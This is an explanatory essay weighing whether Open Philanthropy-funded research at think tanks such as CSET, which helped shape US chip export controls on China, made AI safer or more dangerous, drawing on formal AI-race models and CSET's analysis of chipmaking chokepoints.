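# Did safety-funded research on competition with China help or hurt AI safety?

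## The question and the background it needs

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that developers need to build artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make those chips. Some of the thinking behind the restrictions came from Washington research institutes funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI because it fears AI could cause a catastrophe. People from those institutes later helped design the rules. People funded by the foundation are on both sides of a long argument about whether the research and the restrictions made advanced AI safer or more dangerous.

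Defenders say the controls slowed a rival, gave more time for precautions, and helped make it possible to govern AI through its hardware. Critics say the research contributed to a race between the two countries and damaged cooperation that both will need, and that safety money supported a hawkish foreign policy. In this dispute, AI safety means preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse.

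### Why developers need so many chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights as the model processes large amounts of data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the processing power that does this arithmetic, both during training and when the finished model answers users. Most of it comes from specialised chips, especially graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images.

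The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining, the long first stage of training, used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. A single chip would have needed about 368 years, if it could hold the model at all. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, then took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips. For each chip that updated the model, four or five others ran it to produce attempts, more than 100 million in total.

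The leading laboratories run many such jobs at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to compute equal to about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit), about 17 times as much as two years earlier. About half went to research and training and the other half to serving around a billion users. Epoch AI had also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a developer that cannot get chips loses the chance to train a very big model, and it can also test fewer ideas and serve fewer customers.

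According to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, the computing power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A buyer that keeps all its old chips but can't get new ones therefore falls behind quickly.

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chip production depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia designs the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and those factories need lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Each of these is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny others access to it.

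### Export controls

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. The American rules on chips rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed regulations. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its technical characteristics, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

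BIS can aim a control at a buyer or at a type of technology. Its Entity List names particular companies, such as the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, and sellers need a licence to supply them. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this list. The Biden administration added companies to it but also set technical limits on what any buyer in China could get, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. The rules also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, and some goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment, so Washington can regulate a chip made in Taiwan.

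A licence requirement can be close to a ban or fairly mild, depending on how BIS treats applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses by default, and some lawyers regard this as shutting off the trade altogether. Under case-by-case review, an exporter has a real chance of approval. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes this change. Because the controls vary in strictness, anyone making a claim about their effect has to specify which version they mean.

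Export controls have also expanded in scope. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces their path from chips to the weights of the most advanced closed models. A January 2025 rule controlled those weights for the first time, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. In 2026 a government letter went further and required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere.

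The Congressional Research Service describes the aim of the chip controls as keeping the American lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. More recently, Washington has increasingly used export controls as a general tool of foreign policy, according to *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. These aims concern security and advantage, so any benefit to AI safety was a by-product, or came about because some of the people who shaped the rules also had safety in mind.

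### Compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking, licensing or limiting the chips it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for it, which is that chips are physical objects and so are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Only a few firms can make the chips, sellers can refuse to supply particular customers, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and a large cluster draws so much power that it is hard to hide.

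Export controls are one form of compute governance. Sastry and colleagues group them with government spending on domestic chip supply and subsidised access to computing for universities. Compute governance can also cover domestic developers. A presidential order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked on returning to office, required American developers to notify the government of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sastry and colleagues also explore ideas such as an international register of AI chips and limits on how many chips a user can link together.

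Export controls differ from these other tools in whom they restrain, which matters a good deal for the argument. An export control restrains foreign buyers but doesn't govern how carefully American companies must behave with the chips they can buy. A reporting rule or a register could bind the leading developers themselves, and could in principle bind both countries under a treaty. Many people who care about AI safety value the China controls mainly as a step towards such tools.

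The hope has some technical basis. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and to notice when it has passed through a third country. It argues that the controls do not provide this ability themselves, and concludes that mechanisms in the hardware must. But Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting off particular countries can worsen geopolitical tension and strengthen those countries' incentive to build their own chip industry.

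### The donors and the think tanks

Open Philanthropy was built around the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and it reports giving more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many early AI safety donors and staff came from EA. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* gives the purpose of its AI programme as reducing the risk of global catastrophe, and lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the dangers.

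The foundation is by far the largest donor in the field. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on guesswork from public information, puts the foundation's AI safety giving at about $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. It estimates that the next largest donor in 2025, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million.

A safety-funded think tank is a policy research organization that gets a substantial part of its funding for AI work from donors whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic AI risk. The term describes only the source of the money, so the staff may not share the donors' fears and the research may not be about safety.

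The clearest case is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's money. Three grants recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, from 2019 to 2021, total about $102 million. The donor list in CSET's *Funding Policy* places only Open Philanthropy in the top band, for gifts of $10 million or more, with Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation in the band below. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said in a CSET announcement that experts shape the research agenda and that the funding frees researchers from short-term deliverables. That may well be right, but a foundation still influences which subjects get attention when it chooses to pay for a centre on security and AI.

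The label fits other organisations less well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that RAND, the old and much larger defence research organisation, also took Open Philanthropy money, but RAND has many other funders, so the term can apply only to its AI work. For the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, Open Philanthropy records paying for outreach about one report, Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, which would not by itself meet the definition.

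Influence on chip policy doesn't show that an organization is safety-funded either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) employed Gregory Allen, and both Sastry and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service cite his analyses of the chip controls. The Institute for Progress, a younger think tank, has also taken part in the chip debate. Calling either think tank safety-funded would require evidence about who pays for its AI work.

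At least one critic also receives money from the foundation. Transformer, an AI policy publication that has run one of the fuller arguments against the idea of an AI race, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

### How the work could have helped

The claim that this research helped AI safety depends on a chain of smaller claims:

1. Safety donors paid for research on China, chips and AI that nobody else would have done, or not so soon.
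2. That research shaped American policy.
3. The policy slowed China's progress in AI.
4. The slowdown gave the leading developers more lead time, the distance (usually in months) between the leader and the next in line.
5. Somebody used the time to make AI safer.

All five links have to hold. If each had an independent four-in-five chance of being true, the whole chain would have about one chance in three. The real links are matters of degree and are not independent, so the calculation only illustrates that a strong case for the early links does not establish the later ones. Grant records and careers can settle much about the money and the policy. It is harder to establish whether China slowed down, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without the controls. It is harder still to establish how any time gained was used. Shortly before Trump returned to office, the Carnegie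 Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote in an analysis that American firms or regulators could "in theory" use their dominance to take safety measures. Safety gains nothing if they use a lead to build the next model sooner.

One branch of the argument avoids part of this difficulty. The controls might have helped safety even if China hardly slowed, provided that they gave governments the legal powers and technical experience to track AI chips, and that governments later use those powers for safety.

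### How it could have hurt

Like the case for help, the case for harm starts with the claims that the funding produced research and that the research shaped policy. Critics say the work raised hostility between the two governments, gave American companies a reason to build faster with fewer rules, and closed off cooperation on shared dangers. They also say it pushed China to make its own chips, which would in time remove the chokepoint that gave Washington its leverage. Any one of these effects could do damage even if the others did not occur, so in that respect the case for harm is easier to make than the case for help.

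The first two work through race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to cut precautions for fear that a rival will get there first. When Open Philanthropy founded CSET, it warned in its case for the grant that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make accidents and arms races much more likely, and it hoped that better advice would steer officials away from this. Defenders of export controls also appeal to race dynamics. The Carnegie Endowment reported their argument that exporting large numbers of chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could turn a two-way race into one with three or four competitors and leave everyone less room for testing.

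Critics still have to show that the safety-funded work made a difference. Transformer mostly blames technology companies for the race story, and its chronology includes Mark Zuckerberg warning the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, before CSET existed. The controls also cannot have given Beijing the idea of self-reliance in chips, because China adopted a national policy for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But they may have made self-reliance more urgent and given Chinese chipmakers a captive market, and this is the claim worth testing.

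### Which harm counts

Arguments about the controls often don't distinguish between harm to US–China relations, American business and AI safety. Only harm to AI safety is relevant to whether safety money did what its donors intended.

The commercial complaint is that chip designers and cloud companies may lose billions of dollars in sales. The Carnegie Endowment cites American controls on commercial satellites as a precedent, since they may have helped foreign space industries grow. The losses matter to Nvidia's shareholders, but they affect safety only if the lost sales fund a rival supply chain beyond the reach of any future oversight, or if they change how much care some developer takes.

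Likewise, damage to relations between the two governments is a safety problem only when it prevents something that would have lowered the risk, such as an agreement on testing, or persuades officials on either side that precautions are not essential. A quarrel over chips could hurt both countries without making AI more dangerous. A policy that pleases both sides can also reduce safety. Unrestricted sales of the best chips would please Nvidia and probably Beijing, but if the defenders of the controls are right about racing, those sales would also leave less time to make AI safe.

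## 2013–2021: early theories of AI races and of slowing a rival

Well before CSET opened or the US restricted any AI chips, some researchers argued that AI developers would be less careful in a close race than with a comfortable lead. The best-known formal version is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied catastrophic risks. The paper models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It assumes that this AI would transform the world and that a team could build it sooner by taking fewer precautions.

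The model is very simple, but it has separate terms for how far ahead the leader is and how hostile the competitors are to each other. Defenders of the chip controls mostly talk about the lead and critics mostly about the hostility, so the model is convenient for comparing their claims.

### How the model works

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

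Enmity, e, measures how bad a team thinks losing the race would be compared with a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the losing team's payoff is 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government that became more afraid of disaster would therefore have a lower e, even if its opinion of the other government stayed the same.

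Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

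In the case with no information, suppose all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose total safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

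More enmity never lowers the risk in any of the three cases, and it raises the risk whenever teams cut corners. More teams usually raise it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the paper's formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

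Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. For two teams with µ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once they know everyone's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This suggests that a think tank could make the race more dangerous by finding out how far China is behind. However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 article by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, finds that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and harder when they learn that they are close. The effect of such research on risk therefore depends on what it finds and whether it is right.

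### Two teams and a known lead

The case that best fits the argument about export controls has two teams that both know the size of the lead. Call the lead d (Armstrong and colleagues write it as Δ). The result takes four steps:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To win, the laggard has to make up the gap, so its own safety must be below s − d.
2. If the laggard only just undercuts the leader, it wins with an AI that is safe with probability s − d. Its expected payoff is therefore s − d.
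3. If the laggard holds back, the leader wins with an AI that is safe with probability s, and a safe loss is worth 1 − e to the laggard. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. The laggard undercuts if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being greater than d/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is d/e or 1, whichever is smaller. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

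With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk is 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That gamble would be worth about 0.5 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.4, so the laggard would take the gamble and the risk would rise to about 50%. A leader in this model can therefore increase the risk by being more careful than its lead allows.

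One unit of d equals what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions would delay a developer by ten months, a lead of 0.3 is roughly three months.

Now suppose that export controls slow the laggard and the lead grows to 0.4. The result depends on what happens to enmity:

| Situation | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
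| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Longer lead, somewhat more enmity | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Longer lead, much more enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The risk depends only on the ratio of d to e, so the controls reduce it if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. In this example the lead grows by a third, so the benefit disappears once enmity has also grown by a third. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China. But in this model, defenders of the controls can be right that they increased the lead, and critics can be right that they increased enmity, without either side having shown whether the controls made AI safer.

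Armstrong and colleagues suggested measures such as building trust between nations, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging teams into joint projects. They didn't propose slowing a rival, and an export control is close to the opposite of sharing technology. But their result about the number of teams gives some support to keeping advanced chips away from a third or fourth competitor.

### What the model leaves out

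In the model, the race happens once, with a fixed lead, so the laggard cannot respond by building its own chips. Suppose the controls raise the lead to 0.4 for a few years, but the laggard's new chip industry later cuts it to 0.2. With enmity still at 0.5, the risk in the later race is 60%, up from 40% at the start. Whether the controls were a good idea would then depend on when the dangerous systems arrived, which the model does not include.

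Other models do include time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), competitors go through many rounds, with a small prize for each and a very large one at the end, and they may have to skip safety steps to go faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between countries while compute grows. It takes the growth in compute as given, but acknowledges that investment decisions could change how long a country takes to catch up. One would need to understand that effect to judge how quickly China's chipmakers could catch up.

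The laggard in the 2013 model also never wins when both sides know the lead, so its willingness to cut corners affects the risk only by leading the leader to cut corners too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft from the month after the October controls, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which both sides gain knowledge over many periods, with some luck involved. When the two are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to gamble on winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much hope, it holds back and the risk is lower than in a close race. This is a problem for the simple case for controls. In the 2013 model, any increase in the lead reduces the risk until the leader reaches total safety, but in the 2022 model it could be dangerous to leave a hostile rival behind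 and still in contention.

Armstrong and colleagues say that teams could agree to avoid a race to the bottom, but they don't model such agreements either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, and assumes that racing to victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its formulas suggest that a longer lead makes the leader readier to pause and the laggard less so. In the setting where the winner gets everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, two equal states will both stick to a pause if each thinks that losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state is almost certain to win, it will pause however small that ratio is, but the other will pause only if it puts the ratio above about 4.2. The laggard has less reason to agree because a pause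 would keep it in second place. Controls that lengthen the lead could therefore make cooperation harder even if they caused no ill will.

Perhaps the most important omission is that one country can have several competing teams. In the 2013 model, the front-runner's room for precautions depends on its lead over the second-place team. If both teams are American, slowing China doesn't change that lead, so the front-runner has no more room for precautions than before.

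Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how much labs can race without a foreign rival. In the paper's model, three competing labs go from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on how much of their compute goes to research, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If only one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

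Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the model so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. These numbers are therefore not forecasts, and I would put more weight on the model's structure than on them.

The structure alone shows that a lead over China improves safety only if something also stops the American labs from using it up by racing each other. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made chip controls part of an argument for slowing AI development in the United States.

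### The danger of race talk

Teams in these models respond to what they believe about each other. In the earlier example, the lead was 0.3 and enmity was 0.5. If both sides wrongly believe that the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the risk doubles from 40% to 80%, though nobody's capability has changed. Persuading people that losing would be a calamity also raises the risk, because it increases enmity, e.

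Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined this danger without a formal model. They warned that both an actual race and describing AI development as a race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. They also asked how researchers should respond, and looked for ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration instead. The paper jointly won the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, so the warning was well known in the field before CSET opened.

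Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that "beliefs matter" in a race for very advanced AI, in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The slides describe an ideal in which the world develops AI cooperatively and people everywhere are convinced they will share the benefits. In the 2013 model, a believable promise to share would lower e, because losing the race would be less bad.

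Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, with companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI. This makes their argument harder to apply to a think tank, because a report on China's chip industry may be accurate and useful and still strengthen the impression of a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes the stronger view that a race makes precaution, cooperation and dialogue less likely, whether it is real or only a story.

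Some Washington institutes that critics later blamed for race talk had warned against it. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) said the arms-race narrative misread AI's risks and created new ones. CSET's *Mainframes*, which cites the 2013 race model, warned that great powers that believed they were in an arms race might neglect safety and find it harder to cooperate.

CSET's researchers also searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of articles using this frame grew, but their share of all the AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the frame to explain events, though a growing share used it to urge action or criticised it. The Americans who most often used it to urge action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

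Like Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate, these figures suggest that the story of an AI race is older than CSET. They provide little evidence about whether safety-funded researchers later strengthened it. Three publications are a small sample, and a count of articles can't show what officials believed or whether any developer took less care as a result. In 2018 it was plausible that race rhetoric would lead developers to cut corners, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics could fairly ask for an example.

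### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote about the same tension in his 2021 Cold Takes blog essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* The essay starts from the view that AI may automate scientific research within decades and cause an explosion of new technology, and it describes two ways of thinking about how to make this go well.

In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing such AI too quickly or recklessly. The worst of all is misaligned AI, which has its own objectives and pushes humans aside. The second worst is a world in which countries with extremely advanced technology race to outpace each other, perhaps to the point of war. Proponents of this frame want to build trust between the major powers, oppose hawkish foreign policy, and discourage heavy government and private investment in AI.

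In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops advanced AI first. The leading government might be authoritarian, use the technology to entrench its own power, or understand the risks less well than another would. People who hold this view may want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or support companies they expect to make wise decisions. Karnofsky points out that actions that look important in one frame often look harmful in the other.

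Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition for reasons that had little to do with its merits. People find it more exciting to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to help everyone avoid a shared disaster, and they are too confident about who the good guys are. They can also make money by working to speed up a favoured country or company. Falling behind a frightening rival is easier to imagine than misaligned AI, which is abstract and sounds like science fiction. As a result, people could play down the risk of misalignment and rush to deploy unsafe systems.

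Open Philanthropy had been funding CSET for two years by then, so Open Philanthropy's leaders knew about the danger that critics would later accuse it of ignoring. Its grants still may not have avoided that danger, because a think tank that wants to be heard in Washington has a strong incentive to talk about competition, for much the same reasons Karnofsky gave.

In the essay, however, Karnofsky put serious weight on both frames, including competition, and was unsure which was more useful. In a short aside, he even gave a cautious reason for haste: one country might need a clear enough lead to take its time later and avoid misaligned AI. People later made a very similar safety case for the chip controls.

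The 2013 model treats getting ahead by hurrying and getting ahead by slowing the rival alike, because only the gap matters in it. But the two can leave different amounts of time for safety research. In Gan's model, a year of that research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage of development by about 64%. A country that hurries loses some of that time, while one that slows its rival need not, provided its own companies don't speed up. So a person who favours caution can consistently support export controls and oppose a national programme to build AI faster.

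Such a person would still have to weigh the hostility the controls cause, and its weight depends partly on how hard AI is to align. If alignment is easy, it matters more who wins, but if it is very hard, even a long lead may not be enough without cooperation. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. The essay's list of actions that seemed helpful either way includes technical alignment research, work on these strategic questions, and getting more people who take the risks seriously into AI companies and governments, but not slowing another country.

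## 2019–2020: safety money pays for research on China and chips

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Georgetown University called CSET the largest centre in the country for AI and policy, and Matheny said demand for analysis of the subject had grown much faster than supply. By the end of 2020, CSET's researchers had published a detailed case for restricting China's access to the machines that make advanced chips.

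### The grant and its risks

Open Philanthropy gave the money so that officials would have good advisers, not to promote a particular policy. It expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and it thought the effects of their decisions would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. It judged that Matheny was unusually attentive to the dangers of new technologies and that people in defence and intelligence respected him.

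Matheny's team was always likely to study China. William Hannas had been a leading analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing, studying the Chinese AI industry. One of CSET's goals was to assess technology in countries that interested American policymakers. Another was to prepare people for important policy jobs, so CSET intended for its researchers to move into government, as they later did.

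The foundation also recorded its concern that advice on advanced AI might be premature, because the risks were still speculative and poorly understood. It worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and security in a way that caused governments to regulate too early and do harm. The case for the grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and the foundation wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left.

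The list omits the danger that matters most in the later dispute, that CSET's own research might encourage the pursuit of technological superiority. The foundation had named that pursuit as a threat when it argued for the grant, but it seems to have thought of CSET only as a remedy.

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for the foundation, discussed a more general form of the problem in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). He wrote that the foundation often couldn't tell whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad in the long run, which he called "sign uncertainty". In his example, a grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 40 units. If the chance of benefit is instead 25%, and there is a 15% chance of an equally large harm, the expected value falls to 10 units.

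Because of this uncertainty, the foundation often paid for research, training and advice instead of backing specific goals. Muehlhauser counted CSET among the grants meant to improve advice on matters such as competition between great powers. The foundation's approach was reasonable, but once CSET recommended a particular export control, someone still had to judge whether it would do more good than harm.

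Open Philanthropy gave CSET two more grants in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, which brought its total above $100 million. Dewey Murdick had by then succeeded Matheny as director, so the foundation evidently thought CSET deserved support without Matheny. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and that the new one validated CSET's work. CSET could point to more than 120 reports, citations by the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and former staff at the National Security Council. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether that influence reduced the risks that worried the donor.

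### Why the newest chips mattered

CSET's argument about chips began with the cost of using old ones. A developer can train a model on them, but it takes longer and uses far more electricity. *AI Chips*, an April 2020 CSET report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, attributed the advantage of the best AI chips to newer manufacturing processes and designs better suited to AI.

Newer processes make smaller transistors, the switches that do a chip's calculations, and these run faster on less power. In a short companion paper, *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), Khan estimated that chips from the newest processes were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar old ones over a typical three-year life, counting the cost of both making and running them.

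The gain from design could be much larger. A general-purpose processor mostly does calculations in sequence, while an AI chip does many identical ones at once. AI chips also use less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors, and can fetch data from memory faster. Khan estimated that these features made AI chips 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary chips. Together, the two gains came to between 100 and 10,000 times.

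By these estimates, a training job that costs $10 million on the best AI chips would cost at least $100 million on AI chips made with an old process, and between $1 billion and $100 billion on old general-purpose chips.

The smaller multiple is more relevant to a policy aimed at factories. China could still design specialised AI chips and make them with older processes, so without access to modern factories it would mainly lose the gain from better manufacturing. A tenfold increase in costs would ruin most companies, but a government might pay it for a few projects it considered vital. Khan also counted any process at 16 nanometres (nm) or below as state of the art. The number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer. The best factories were moving to 5 nm in 2020, but China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had just begun making small numbers of chips at 14 nm, so China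 was already producing some chips in Khan's top category.

### Where the chokepoints were

To make an advanced chip, a company needs software to design it, a factory (or "fab") to produce it, and dozens of types of machine for the fab. The most important machines are for photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Khan had set out where China was vulnerable in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). He added more figures with Carrick Flynn in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), which CSET produced with the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank. These papers and *AI Chips* give roughly this picture:

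| Stage | Who controlled it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | American firms dominated | Chinese designers depended on American software |
| Fabs at 16 nm or below | American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms had 95.3% of capacity, adjusted for quality | 1.1% |
| Chipmaking machines of all kinds | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the market | About 2% |
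| Lithography for chips at 45 nm or below | ASML and Japan's Nikon; only ASML made the most advanced type | One firm was developing machines for 90 nm |

Khan called lithography the primary chokepoint. American and Japanese firms dominated the secondary ones, the machines that add material to the silicon, etch it away and check the results. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all stopped selling their advanced machines to China, he expected Chinese fabs to end up making chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a process that first reached mass production in 2003.

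In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Flynn compared chipmaking machines with other things a government might try to control, such as software. Developers around the world could already download most general-purpose AI software for free. An advanced lithography machine cost about $116 million, and its only manufacturer made a few dozen a year and couldn't keep up with orders. These machines are hard to copy, and their size and rarity make them hard to steal or smuggle.

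After consulting experts, Khan concluded that China mainly lacked the know-how that engineers learn on the job. Money and blueprints couldn't easily replace it. But he acknowledged that it was unclear how long a concerted effort to acquire this knowledge would take. A few months later, he wrote that the United States and its allies could together keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade.

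Khan and Flynn estimated that equipment controls would reduce China's share of world fab capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when adjusted for quality. They assumed that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below as its imported machines wore out. The estimate is therefore a measure of how much China would lose if the policy worked, but it isn't evidence that the policy would work.

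The weak point was whether China would respond by making its own machines. CSET thought it would fail, but China had not yet tried very hard. Flynn noted that existing restrictions on equipment hadn't prompted much of this, probably because the machines were so difficult and expensive to produce. But governments usually granted licences for equipment a generation or two behind the best, so Chinese fabs had little reason to buy inferior local machines. A strict ban would give them a reason. China's spending also fits this explanation. Of the first $12.7 billion from one state chip fund, 65% went to fabs and only 8% to equipment and materials, according to Khan and Flynn.

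In 2019, Khan had warned that suppliers might lose sales or move operations to countries without controls, and that Beijing might retaliate. China provided 15% of revenue at ASML and 30% at Applied Materials, the American equipment maker. By April 2020, Khan and Flynn were recommending that all three governments refuse licences by default. They expected little or no long-term loss of revenue, because fabs outside China would meet the world's demand for chips and buy the machines instead. This is plausible for the equipment industry as a whole, but the body of their paper doesn't discuss retaliation.

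The idea of using chips as leverage predates CSET. In 2018, the Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an advanced lithography machine to China. Khan cited a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states exploit control of international networks, and Flynn cited a CSIS study of China's pursuit of chip independence, published the month CSET launched. CSET's contribution was to connect the cost of training AI to particular machines and to say which controls a government should impose on them. Somebody else might well have done this eventually, but the safety money probably made it happen sooner.

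### Denying the machines and selling the chips

The early proposal was quite different from the later policy. Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to deny China chipmaking machines but keep selling it advanced chips for peaceful commercial use, though not to its military or surveillance apparatus. Chinese fabs would struggle to find customers as long as Chinese companies could buy good foreign chips, whereas cutting off those chips would give the fabs a protected market.

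Flynn gave the example of the TaihuLight supercomputer. When American export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used locally designed ones. The machine was the world's fastest for two years, and Chinese chipmakers gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would have gone to Intel. Flynn concluded that broader controls on AI chips would backfire unless governments first restricted the equipment for making them.

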